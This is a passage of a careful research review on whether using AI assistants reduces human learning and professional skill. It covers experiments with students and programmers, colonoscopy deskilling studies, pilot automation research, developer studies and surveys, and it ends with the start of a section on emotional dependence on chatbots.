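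The exam came straight after the practice, so it can't show whether the gap lasted. Nobody tested the students just before they practised, so the chatbot group could have forgotten something they knew, but it is much more likely that they learned less from the session.

### Giving up sooner

People who have just used AI may do badly alone because they have practised less, or because they stop trying sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured both in three online experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. Participants worked through a series of problems and could skip any. Some had an OpenAI GPT-5-based assistant in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone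 had three more problems to do alone.

| Last three problems, without AI | People | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in Experiment 1 is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, because they wanted to study people who could do basic fractions. But participants with the assistant could pass this threshold by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. Many of the weakest participants therefore stayed in the AI group, while similar participants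 in the control group were excluded.

Experiment 2 fixed this by having everyone first solve three easy problems alone. Liu and colleagues used only these problems and the attention check to decide whom to exclude, and they excluded similar shares of both groups, about 12% and 13%. They also gave the control group a sidebar containing solutions those participants had already seen, and removed it when the AI group lost access to the AI. The gap shrank to 6 points but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not significant.

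The reading experiment used SAT practice questions, and its groups differed significantly in both solving and skipping, although Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. In all three experiments, even if people would have solved everything they skipped, the extra skipping could account for at most about half of the gap in solved problems, and the rest comes from wrong answers.

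Participants received the same payment however many problems they solved, and were told that wrong answers carried no penalty. Skipping a fraction problem is reasonable under those conditions, and someone sitting an exam would have more reason to keep going. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the results as broad evidence that AI lowers persistence in every task.

The experiments also do not show that participants lost their skills in fractions or reading, which they had learned years earlier and would not forget in fifteen minutes. Those with the assistant probably had less chance to warm up, or working alone felt harder after copying. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle alone do not find out what they are capable of. They tested neither idea. Participants did the last three problems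 immediately after losing access to the AI, so the effect may have been gone by the next day.

### Asking for answers or asking for hints

After Experiment 2, the people in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last three problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group, which solved 77% and skipped 7%.

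These figures seem to support asking the assistant for explanations over delegating work to it, but participants chose how to use it. Liu and colleagues note that the groups had similar pretest scores, which suggests that they started with similar ability and motivation, but say that the comparison is not necessarily causal.

The results for the remaining 12% support this caution. These 37 people reported not using the assistant at all, and they solved 89% of the last problems, 12 points more than the control group. Neither group used AI, so AI help cannot explain the difference. Chance may have contributed, because the group was so small, but the non-users were probably also more able or determined than the average participant, in ways that three easy problems didn't reveal. If so, the people who asked for answers may have been less able or determined to begin with, and would have done worse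 than average even without AI.

Randomly assigning people to get either hints or answers would settle whether withholding answers helps them learn. Bastani's study comes close, since students could not choose whether the tutor gave them hints, and the tutor group's exam results suggest that withholding answers does help. But the tutor was also more accurate than the chatbot, which may explain some of the difference between the two groups' results.

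### Learning an unfamiliar programming library

Marta produced dozens of scripts without learning to write one. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested something similar with 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers. All used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code, and finding errors in it.

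The programmers with AI did clearly worse on the quiz, averaging 50% compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper describes the gap as 17%, although the difference it reports, 4.15 points out of 27, is closer to 15%. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 17% from Turkey, because the Turkish students lost about 5 points out of 100, while these programmers scored at least 15 points lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. None of the programmers had used Trio before, so the lower scores reflect a failure to acquire a skill.

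The largest gap was in finding errors. The people who worked without AI met more errors and had to fix them alone, so they got more practice at finding them. People also need this skill to check code that an AI has written.

On average, participants with AI were not significantly faster. Some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. But all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because the others got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints for everyone, because they wanted to study how people learn Trio. The lack of a clear speed gain is therefore partly due to the study's design, and doesn't show that AI fails to save programmers time.

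Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants and sorted those with AI into six patterns of use.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time, minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
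| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

Seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took a little less time. This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the result has the same weakness as the comparison of hints and answers. Someone who is curious about a new library will ask more about it and learn more from any source. The people who scored worst kept asking the AI to troubleshoot, and they may have done so because they were already lost.

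The programmers had to write a message each time they wanted help, whereas newer coding agents write and edit code with much less involvement from the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), computer science students at two American colleges worked with either an agent or a chatbot. Those with the agent sent it about half as many messages during the first task and were more productive, but they understood the code less well and had more trouble extending it. The experiment shows that more automation can mean less understanding, but because both groups used AI, it doesn't show how either would have compared with people writing the code by hand.

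Some of the loss may be in students' memory of their own work, as in the essay experiment at MIT. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment in which 29 students did a programming task with AI and about as many did it without. The AI group scored 89% on the task and the others 69%, but on a quiz about the content immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 41% and the others 53%. One question required students to recall a line from the code they had submitted, which is hard for someone who did not write it.

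On another quiz two days later, the students who had used AI scored 39% and the others scored 52%. The gap had not closed, so it was more than a temporary effect of losing the tool. It hadn't grown significantly either. The students who had used AI had learned less initially, but they forgot at the same rate as the others.

### Experiments that found no loss, or a gain

In an experiment reported in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues asked consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to do data science, which was outside their usual work. One group had training in ChatGPT and could use it. The other had training in Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant tried two of three 90-minute tasks, in coding, statistics and prediction. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT alone would get them wrong.

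In the main sample of 487 consultants who finished both tasks, those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the others in coding, 20 in statistics and 18 in prediction. Their coding scores came close to those of the firm's own data scientists. Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, on topics such as handling missing data, and the two groups did equally well. In Fortune (2024), the researchers wrote that the consultants were "not genuinely 'reskilled'", and compared ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

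That is a fair warning to a company that plans to replace data scientists with consultants who have a chatbot. But the consultants with ChatGPT did much better work and learned no less than those who had struggled through the tasks with a search engine. Wiles and colleagues did not ask the technical questions beforehand, so both groups may have learned something, or neither may have. With only five questions, they could also have missed a modest difference between the groups.

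The control group may have gained no advantage because it struggled. In coding, its members scored on average 63 points below the data scientists, and people learn little from practice when they rarely succeed. In the cover-letter experiments, too, people who practised alone ended up no better than people who did not practise. In Turkey, by contrast, the students had just seen a teacher solve similar problems, so the textbook group was better prepared to practise alone.

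Consultants who had used ChatGPT were more confident than the control group that it could solve problems it could not. On four such questions, they rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher. They had not learned its limits after two sessions of using it, even though they had worked on tasks it could not do alone.

Contractor and Reyes describe several other trials that found no loss of learning. Franco and colleagues (2026) gave 572 students at the University of Nottingham a short lesson in Esperanto, followed by about 20 minutes of practice. Students who could use ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions, but did about as well on an unassisted exam as students who could only browse the web. Brief written advice on using ChatGPT for learning made no significant difference.

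In a trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023), 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned to program over ten sessions, some of them with an AI that generated code. The AI group did far better than the others during the sessions and about as well on a test without AI immediately afterwards. A week later, the AI group scored 0.41 standard deviations higher at modifying code, although the evidence for this difference is weak. These children used AI for longer than the programmers who learned Trio, but showed no loss in learning.

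People can also learn from AI when they have no opportunity to delegate the work to it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared help for mathematics problems written by ChatGPT with help written by human tutors. Among 274 participants, those who got ChatGPT's help improved by 17% and those who got none by about 2%. The differences between ChatGPT's help and the tutors' were not significant. Participants did not have to decide whether to ask a chatbot for the answer, and that decision seems to matter most in the other experiments.

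*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a board-game experiment, found that having used AI neither reliably helped nor reliably hurt players when they later played without it. In the earlier play, the 111 players with AI finished with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 for the 100 players without it. Players who had done best with AI tended to do worse alone. This could mean that they had relied on it most, or that weaker players had leaned on it more. The former AI users nevertheless rated their own success in the unassisted game higher than the other players rated theirs.

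Contractor and Reyes pooled their own result with others from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. This is evidence against the idea that using AI generally impairs learning, but it is a poor prediction for any particular student. Many of the gains in that average came from systems that teachers supervised or that gave hints. The losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, which are closer to the situation of a student working alone with a chatbot and a deadline.

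### Effects over months and years

None of these experiments followed students for long, and most controlled when people could use AI. Two large studies instead used records of ordinary schoolwork from before and after AI chatbots became common.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, by Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, covers 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics, from 2015 to 2025. The researchers could not see who used AI, so they compared word problems with graph problems. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but chatbots are much less useful for graph problems, which require students to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems once ChatGPT appeared.

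Over eleven quarters, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high-school students. It fell by 9% in middle school and did not detectably change in the fifth grade, where children probably have less freedom to use chatbots. The researchers also looked at a placement test on the same platform, which students take either under supervision or at home. After ChatGPT's release, students at home answered word problems faster and faster relative to graph problems, while supervised students showed no such change. This is strong evidence that students were getting help from AI.

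The evidence on learning is weaker than the evidence on time. On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who previously had a 60% chance of answering correctly would now have a chance of about 53%. This estimate comes from 6,698 answers, compared with millions for the figures on time, and its uncertainty range is wide, from a 2% fall to a 44% fall.

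On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. The researchers argue that only AI use can explain both a fall under supervision and a rise without it. But the fall and the rise could have separate causes. If students had become worse at word problems for some other reason, such as weaker reading after the pandemic, their supervised scores would have fallen, while AI use at home would have hidden the decline on unsupervised tests. The records for this part of the study begin only in mid-2020, so nearly all the data from before ChatGPT come from the pandemic and its aftermath. The two types of problem followed similar trends in that period, which is reassuring, but the period was unusual.

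The study also cannot link any one student's AI use to that student's test result, because the learning records and the placement tests come from different groups of people. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. As FutureEd reported, the study does not settle how much AI harms learning. It compares later students with earlier ones, so if AI caused the fall, the later students learned the material less well, but no student necessarily lost knowledge they once had.

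The second set of records does follow the same students over time. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) tracked 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. Students started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare score changes between those who had started and those who had not. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework in 30% less time. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24%, and the full drop took about two years to appear.

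If these estimates are right, experiments that last an hour or a week may miss most of the damage. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who did their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that AI was doing it for them. Strömberg and colleagues found only small losses among AI users who spent about as long on homework as students without AI.

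But nobody assigned these students to use AI. The method accounts for lasting differences between students, such as mathematical ability, but it can't fully account for things that change at the same time as AI use. A teenager who loses interest in school may start handing homework to a chatbot and also stop revising for exams. Some of the drop in scores would then have happened without the chatbot. Still, the drop is large, and its pattern fits the experiment in Turkey, where homework-like practice improved and exam results fell.

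### Do people get worse than they were before?

The main results of these studies all come from comparing different people. Researchers need to test the same people before and after a period of AI use to find out whether they lose a skill. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) did this over a month in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, with 67 people who judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or AI-generated.

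In each session, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items without it. The chatbot raised accuracy by 21% on average while participants were using it. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start of the study. Rani and colleagues conclude that such help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run.

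The study's other measurement was participants' accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, and it did not change significantly over the month. If participants had been losing the skill, this accuracy should have declined too. Trattner also notes that these scores did not detectably improve, so there is no sign that the conversations taught people to judge news for themselves. That is useful to know about a chatbot meant to correct beliefs, but it is a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill.

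The decline at the end of the sessions could have several causes. People may have been tired or bored by the fourth week, or may have stopped concentrating after they finished using the chatbot. Each round contained only four new items per person, so a single extra mistake lowered someone's score by 25 points. In the later sessions, the final round was also longer because it included two items that participants had seen before. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so it is impossible to tell how much accuracy would have fallen without it. A second group that judged the same items over the same four weeks, but read an ordinary article instead of using the chatbot, would have shown whether the chatbot contributed to the decline.

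## Do experienced professionals lose skills they already have?

Unlike a student or a beginner, a professional with twenty years' experience who does worse without AI after using it may well have lost a skill. Few studies have tested experienced professionals. The best known, on colonoscopy, reported a fall in performance within three months, but two other studies of the same procedure found no fall. Research on older kinds of automation, especially in aviation, covers longer periods.

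### Pilots and the ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they regard people as unreliable. But they leave people the tasks they can't automate, which tend to be the hardest, and expect them to watch the machine and take over if it fails. People are poor at watching something that almost never goes wrong, and Bainbridge cited evidence that their attention lapses after about half an hour. They also lose the skills they need to take over, because the machine now does the work that kept them in practice. Since machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, whoever takes over needs more skill than someone who runs the process by hand every day. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may require the most training, because their operators so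 rarely get to practice.

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested part of this argument on 16 airline pilots, who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats this pattern as the best-established model of how automation affects skill.

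Casner and colleagues' study is limited evidence of skill loss. They tested 16 pilots once, without earlier scores or a comparison group who had flown without automation, so the pilots may always have found these tasks harder than steering. Manual skill can also fade. When Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, long-haul pilots flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Long-haul pilots make only a few landings a month, with or without an autopilot, so this is better evidence that people need practice than that automation itself harms them.

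Office workers can lose routine skills too. *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a June 2026 article in Scientific American, describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. They studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system, one without AI, for more than a decade. When the accountants lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Unlike most AI experiments, this study looked at people who had relied on a tool for years and then had to work without it. But it covered only one group of accountants, and it doesn't show how quickly they forgot the tasks or how long they would need to relearn them.

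### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer unless the doctor removes them. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer, so hospitals use the rate as a measure of quality.

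During a colonoscopy, AI systems can now mark possible polyps on the live video. They take over some of the work of noticing polyps, which is closer to the pilots' thinking tasks than to steering. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked how doctors who regularly use such a system perform when it is off.

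Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the system was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

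| | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

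This study is observational, although some papers call it randomised. The mistake is understandable, because the four centres were taking part in a randomised trial of colonoscopies with and without AI. The randomisation supports a comparison between the two right-hand columns of the table. The deskilling claim depends on comparing the first two columns, and nobody randomised whether a patient came before or after the AI arrived.

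The right-hand column shows that even with AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced, although this difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors had become worse at searching and the AI made up for only part of the loss. If so, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group have already lost some of their skill. But the results would also look like this if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

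### Did the doctors change, or did their patients?

The patients did differ in age and sex. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both differences and still found a clear fall in the detection rate. However, they adjusted for age only by whether patients were under 60, so a patient of 61 counted the same as one of 85. They also didn't know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients.

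A change in health policy may matter more. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres used the free capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists who had symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy, and the number of these colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's comments for journalists, *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, that a heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time per patient. That is possible, but the extra colonoscopies partly replaced screening examinations that the study hadn't counted, so the total workload may have risen much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study. The policy change could still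 have brought in different patients.

The study had no records of withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out. If withdrawal time fell, haste would be a likely reason for missed adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues list the missing records among the study's limitations.

Critics also point out that other measures of performance did not significantly decline, but the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is nearly the same proportion as the detection rate. This fall missed statistical significance because the number of adenomas found varies more from patient to patient. The number of advanced adenomas found, the most dangerous kind, did not fall (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). That is more reassuring, but doctors found so few that the study could have missed a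 substantial fall.

The small number of doctors is a more serious problem. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The women account for about two thirds of the shortfall from what the two groups would have found at their old rates. Nobody has a good explanation for why AI would affect women so much more. Perhaps their rate was unusually high before the AI arrived and returned to normal afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues mention this effect, called regression to the mean, as a possible reason why rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest. It can't easily explain why the rate fell at all four centres, unless the first three months were exceptionally good everywhere.

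Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. This fits eye-tracking research by Troya and colleagues, which found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the picture when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who is used to waiting for marks may search less actively without the AI, even if she could search as well as ever when she tried. A missed adenoma is equally dangerous to the patient either way, but a habit is probably easier to correct than a lost skill.

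Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) think the doctors may instead be moving their effort to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining and judging which growths matter. In their letter, which has the same title as the study (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*), they call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. This is a reasonable account of how work can change, but the study did not measure whether doctors got better at anything else.

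In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two of his colleagues compared their results with the study of long-haul pilots and other research on automation. They agreed with another group of critics that the effect might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and harder to spot. Their study had not counted these lesions. But they called the study "hypothesis-generating" and said the field still needed to find out whether the effect was real. Most of the coverage was less cautious. According to the Scientific American article, for instance, the study shows how quickly AI can erode human abilities.

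### Taking the AI away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports the first prospective trial designed to test for both learning and deskilling in colonoscopy. The trial followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

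The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Unlike the adenoma detection rate, this measure doesn't require a laboratory to identify the growth, but it depends on doctors' estimates of size.

| Share with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
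| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found polyps in more patients while the AI was on. Afterwards their rate still looked higher than before they used AI, but their patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Adjusted for these differences, the rate was practically the same as before. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed throughout. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that neither group gained or lost skill.

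This is good evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, not much less than the fall in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced doctors may have been less willing to use it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If the experienced doctors largely ignored the AI and searched as they always had, they had little opportunity to lose the habit.

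The less experienced doctors did their last set of colonoscopies about a year and a half after the first, on average, and might have improved over that time even without AI. If so, an unchanged detection rate would hide a negative effect of AI on their skills. Other research cited in the paper found that trainees' detection rates level off after about 300 colonoscopies, which makes such improvement less likely for some of them. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final stage, too few to say much about them individually. Like the Polish study, the trial had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout.

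Pedersen and colleagues attribute the conflict between the two studies to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A loss might therefore appear while people alternate between working with and without AI, then disappear once they stop using AI. This fits a changed habit, but it also fits a loss of skill that practice reverses, because every colonoscopy used to test the doctors in the final stage also gave them practice.

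### Three years of alternating in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, counts against that explanation. The researchers followed doctors at one hospital from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI, so the doctors alternated between working with and without it, much as the doctors in Poland did. The researchers analyzed 4,712 patients, matching each one examined with AI to a similar one examined without it. They tracked detection with a running total that rises when doctors find adenomas more often than expected and falls when they find them less often.

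Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had a detection rate of at least 25% before the AI was introduced continued to do well without it, and the others showed no significant change. If alternating between working with and without AI were enough to damage the skills of experienced doctors, we would expect some sign of it here.

Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The patients were imperfectly matched too. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues argue that AI would make little difference to finding such large growths, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways nobody had measured. Such differences are likely, but they also weaken the other comparisons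 in the study. Okumura and colleagues accept that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in their periods, doctors and methods to support a firm conclusion.

A doctor's unassisted skill can also decline while patients receive better care. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection among doctors at every skill level. The study measured doctors' performance with the AI available, so it cannot show whether they have become worse without it.

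Evidence from other medical specialties is weaker still. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues (2020) as a sign that people search less effectively when they expect AI help. But that expectation can change how someone reads the next image without reducing their skill at reading images.

### Customer-support agents without their software

After using AI, some workers do better without it than they did before. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, change or ignore. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average.

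When the software failed, agents who had used it for some time kept part of the speed they had gained from it. They had probably learned from its suggestions, just as people learned from AI revisions of cover letters and senior patent lawyers seem to have learned from AI drafts.

This is strong evidence that using AI at work does not inevitably make people worse at their jobs, but it is less informative about experts. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI in business, notes that in an early version of the study, the assistant mainly helped newer and less skilled agents. It did little for the most skilled, who could already write good replies and had less to learn from its suggestions. In the 2025 version, the quality of the most experienced agents' work fell slightly while they had the assistant. An average for all agents could therefore show clear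 learning even if some experts had lost a little skill.

Speed during a failure also measures only part of the job. An agent who has learned a dozen good replies may answer common questions quickly but have become worse at diagnosing unusual faults. Casner and colleagues found a similar problem among pilots, who could still steer but struggled to work out what had gone wrong.

### What professionals fear

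In a March 2026 survey of 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States, 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses said they were concerned about deskilling through over-reliance on AI (Wolters Kluwer, *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report*, 2026). The published question, "How concerned are you about deskilling?", doesn't specify whose skills, so a doctor worried only about her younger colleagues could also say she was concerned. Newspapers and magazines have nevertheless reported the result as professionals' fear of losing their own skills.

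A larger survey, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), asked 1,163 doctors to rate their concern about skill loss in different groups on a five-point scale. Only 28% chose one of the top two ratings for their own skills, compared with 40% for their colleagues' and 70% for those of medical students and trainees. The doctors were therefore most often worried about people who are still learning, which has more to do with the supply of future experts than with the present skills of experienced doctors.

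The difference between 28% and 40% is harder to interpret. The doctors in the survey are one another's colleagues, so they either underestimate the danger to themselves or overestimate it for everyone else. Among doctors with less than ten years in practice, 35% were worried about their own skills, compared with 21% of those with over 30 years. The newer doctors may have more to lose because their skills are less established, or they may use AI more and think about it more often.

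Neither survey tested anyone's skills, and most respondents had not used AI for long. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, the share of doctors who used generative AI at work at least weekly rose from 38% in 2025 to 74% in 2026. Many were therefore predicting a future loss rather than reporting one they had noticed. Wolters Kluwer also sells UpToDate, a medical reference service that its report recommends for checking AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in doctors' doubts about AI.

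### Developers who don't want to work without AI

Software developers provide the clearest evidence of preference. METR, an American organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

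In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that this design no longer worked well. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had left some tasks off their lists to avoid doing them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. In the tasks METR could measure, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new ones 4% less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no benefit. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the missing tasks were often the ones developers expected AI to help with most.

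Some of the reluctance was about pay. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, and people who would put up with tedious work for the first amount might not for the second. Based on its surveys and interviews, METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The Next Web, a technology news site, described the developers' behaviour as dependency, but METR did not. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A developer who says this may still be able to work well without AI but see no reason to spend the extra time. Others may be reluctant because they feel something closer to dependence, but METR's results don't show how many.

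Ten developers worked on some tasks without AI in both of METR's experiments, but comparing their speeds between the two experiments would not be a fair test of whether they had lost skill. They chose different tasks each time, and in the second experiment some developers held back the work they least wanted to do without AI. The remaining tasks may have been easier to do unassisted, which would make the developers look faster than they were. A fair test would give everyone the same new tasks and pay them enough that those who expected to struggle would still take part.

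## When does seeking support from a chatbot become emotional dependence?

It is harder to judge what people gain or lose from using a chatbot for comfort or company than from using AI for work. Suppose Nadia moves to a new city and spends an hour every evening telling a chatbot about her day. This is a habit if she enjoys it, sleeps well and still sees her friends. It has become emotional dependence if she needs the chatbot for comfort and feels distressed without it, or if her other relationships suffer.

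### Signs of dependence

Most of the signs that researchers look for come from the study of addiction, and Nadia's hour a day with the chatbot doesn't establish any of them. She has lost control if she keeps meaning to stop at eleven and is still typing at two. She is continuing despite harm if she is too tired to work properly the next day and does it again that night. Two other signs are feeling distress, not just annoyance, when the service is down, and turning down invitations so that she can talk to the chatbot.

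*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), a psychiatrist's review, describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had ChatGPT play a woman modelled on his idol. He then created five virtual lovers, all based on her. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two characters resembling caring sisters, and to rule out romance. He gradually improved over the next ten days. The lost sleep and poor work were better evidence of a problem than the two hours a day. His infatuation with the idol was part of the cause, though, and the chatbot made it worse.

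Researchers disagree about what to call such cases. Vasiliu arranges the terms as a pyramid, with problematic use at the bottom, dependence above it and addiction at the top. Problematic use causes distress or interferes with daily life, while addiction also involves loss of control and withdrawal symptoms. But Vasiliu says a dependent person may have no clear impairment, so dependence isn't always more serious than problematic use. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and found the terms used inconsistently throughout. One 2025 paper classed AI dependency as a form of behavioural addiction, while another described dependence as generally less severe than addiction. A third study set out to examine "reliance" but actually examined emotional bonds.

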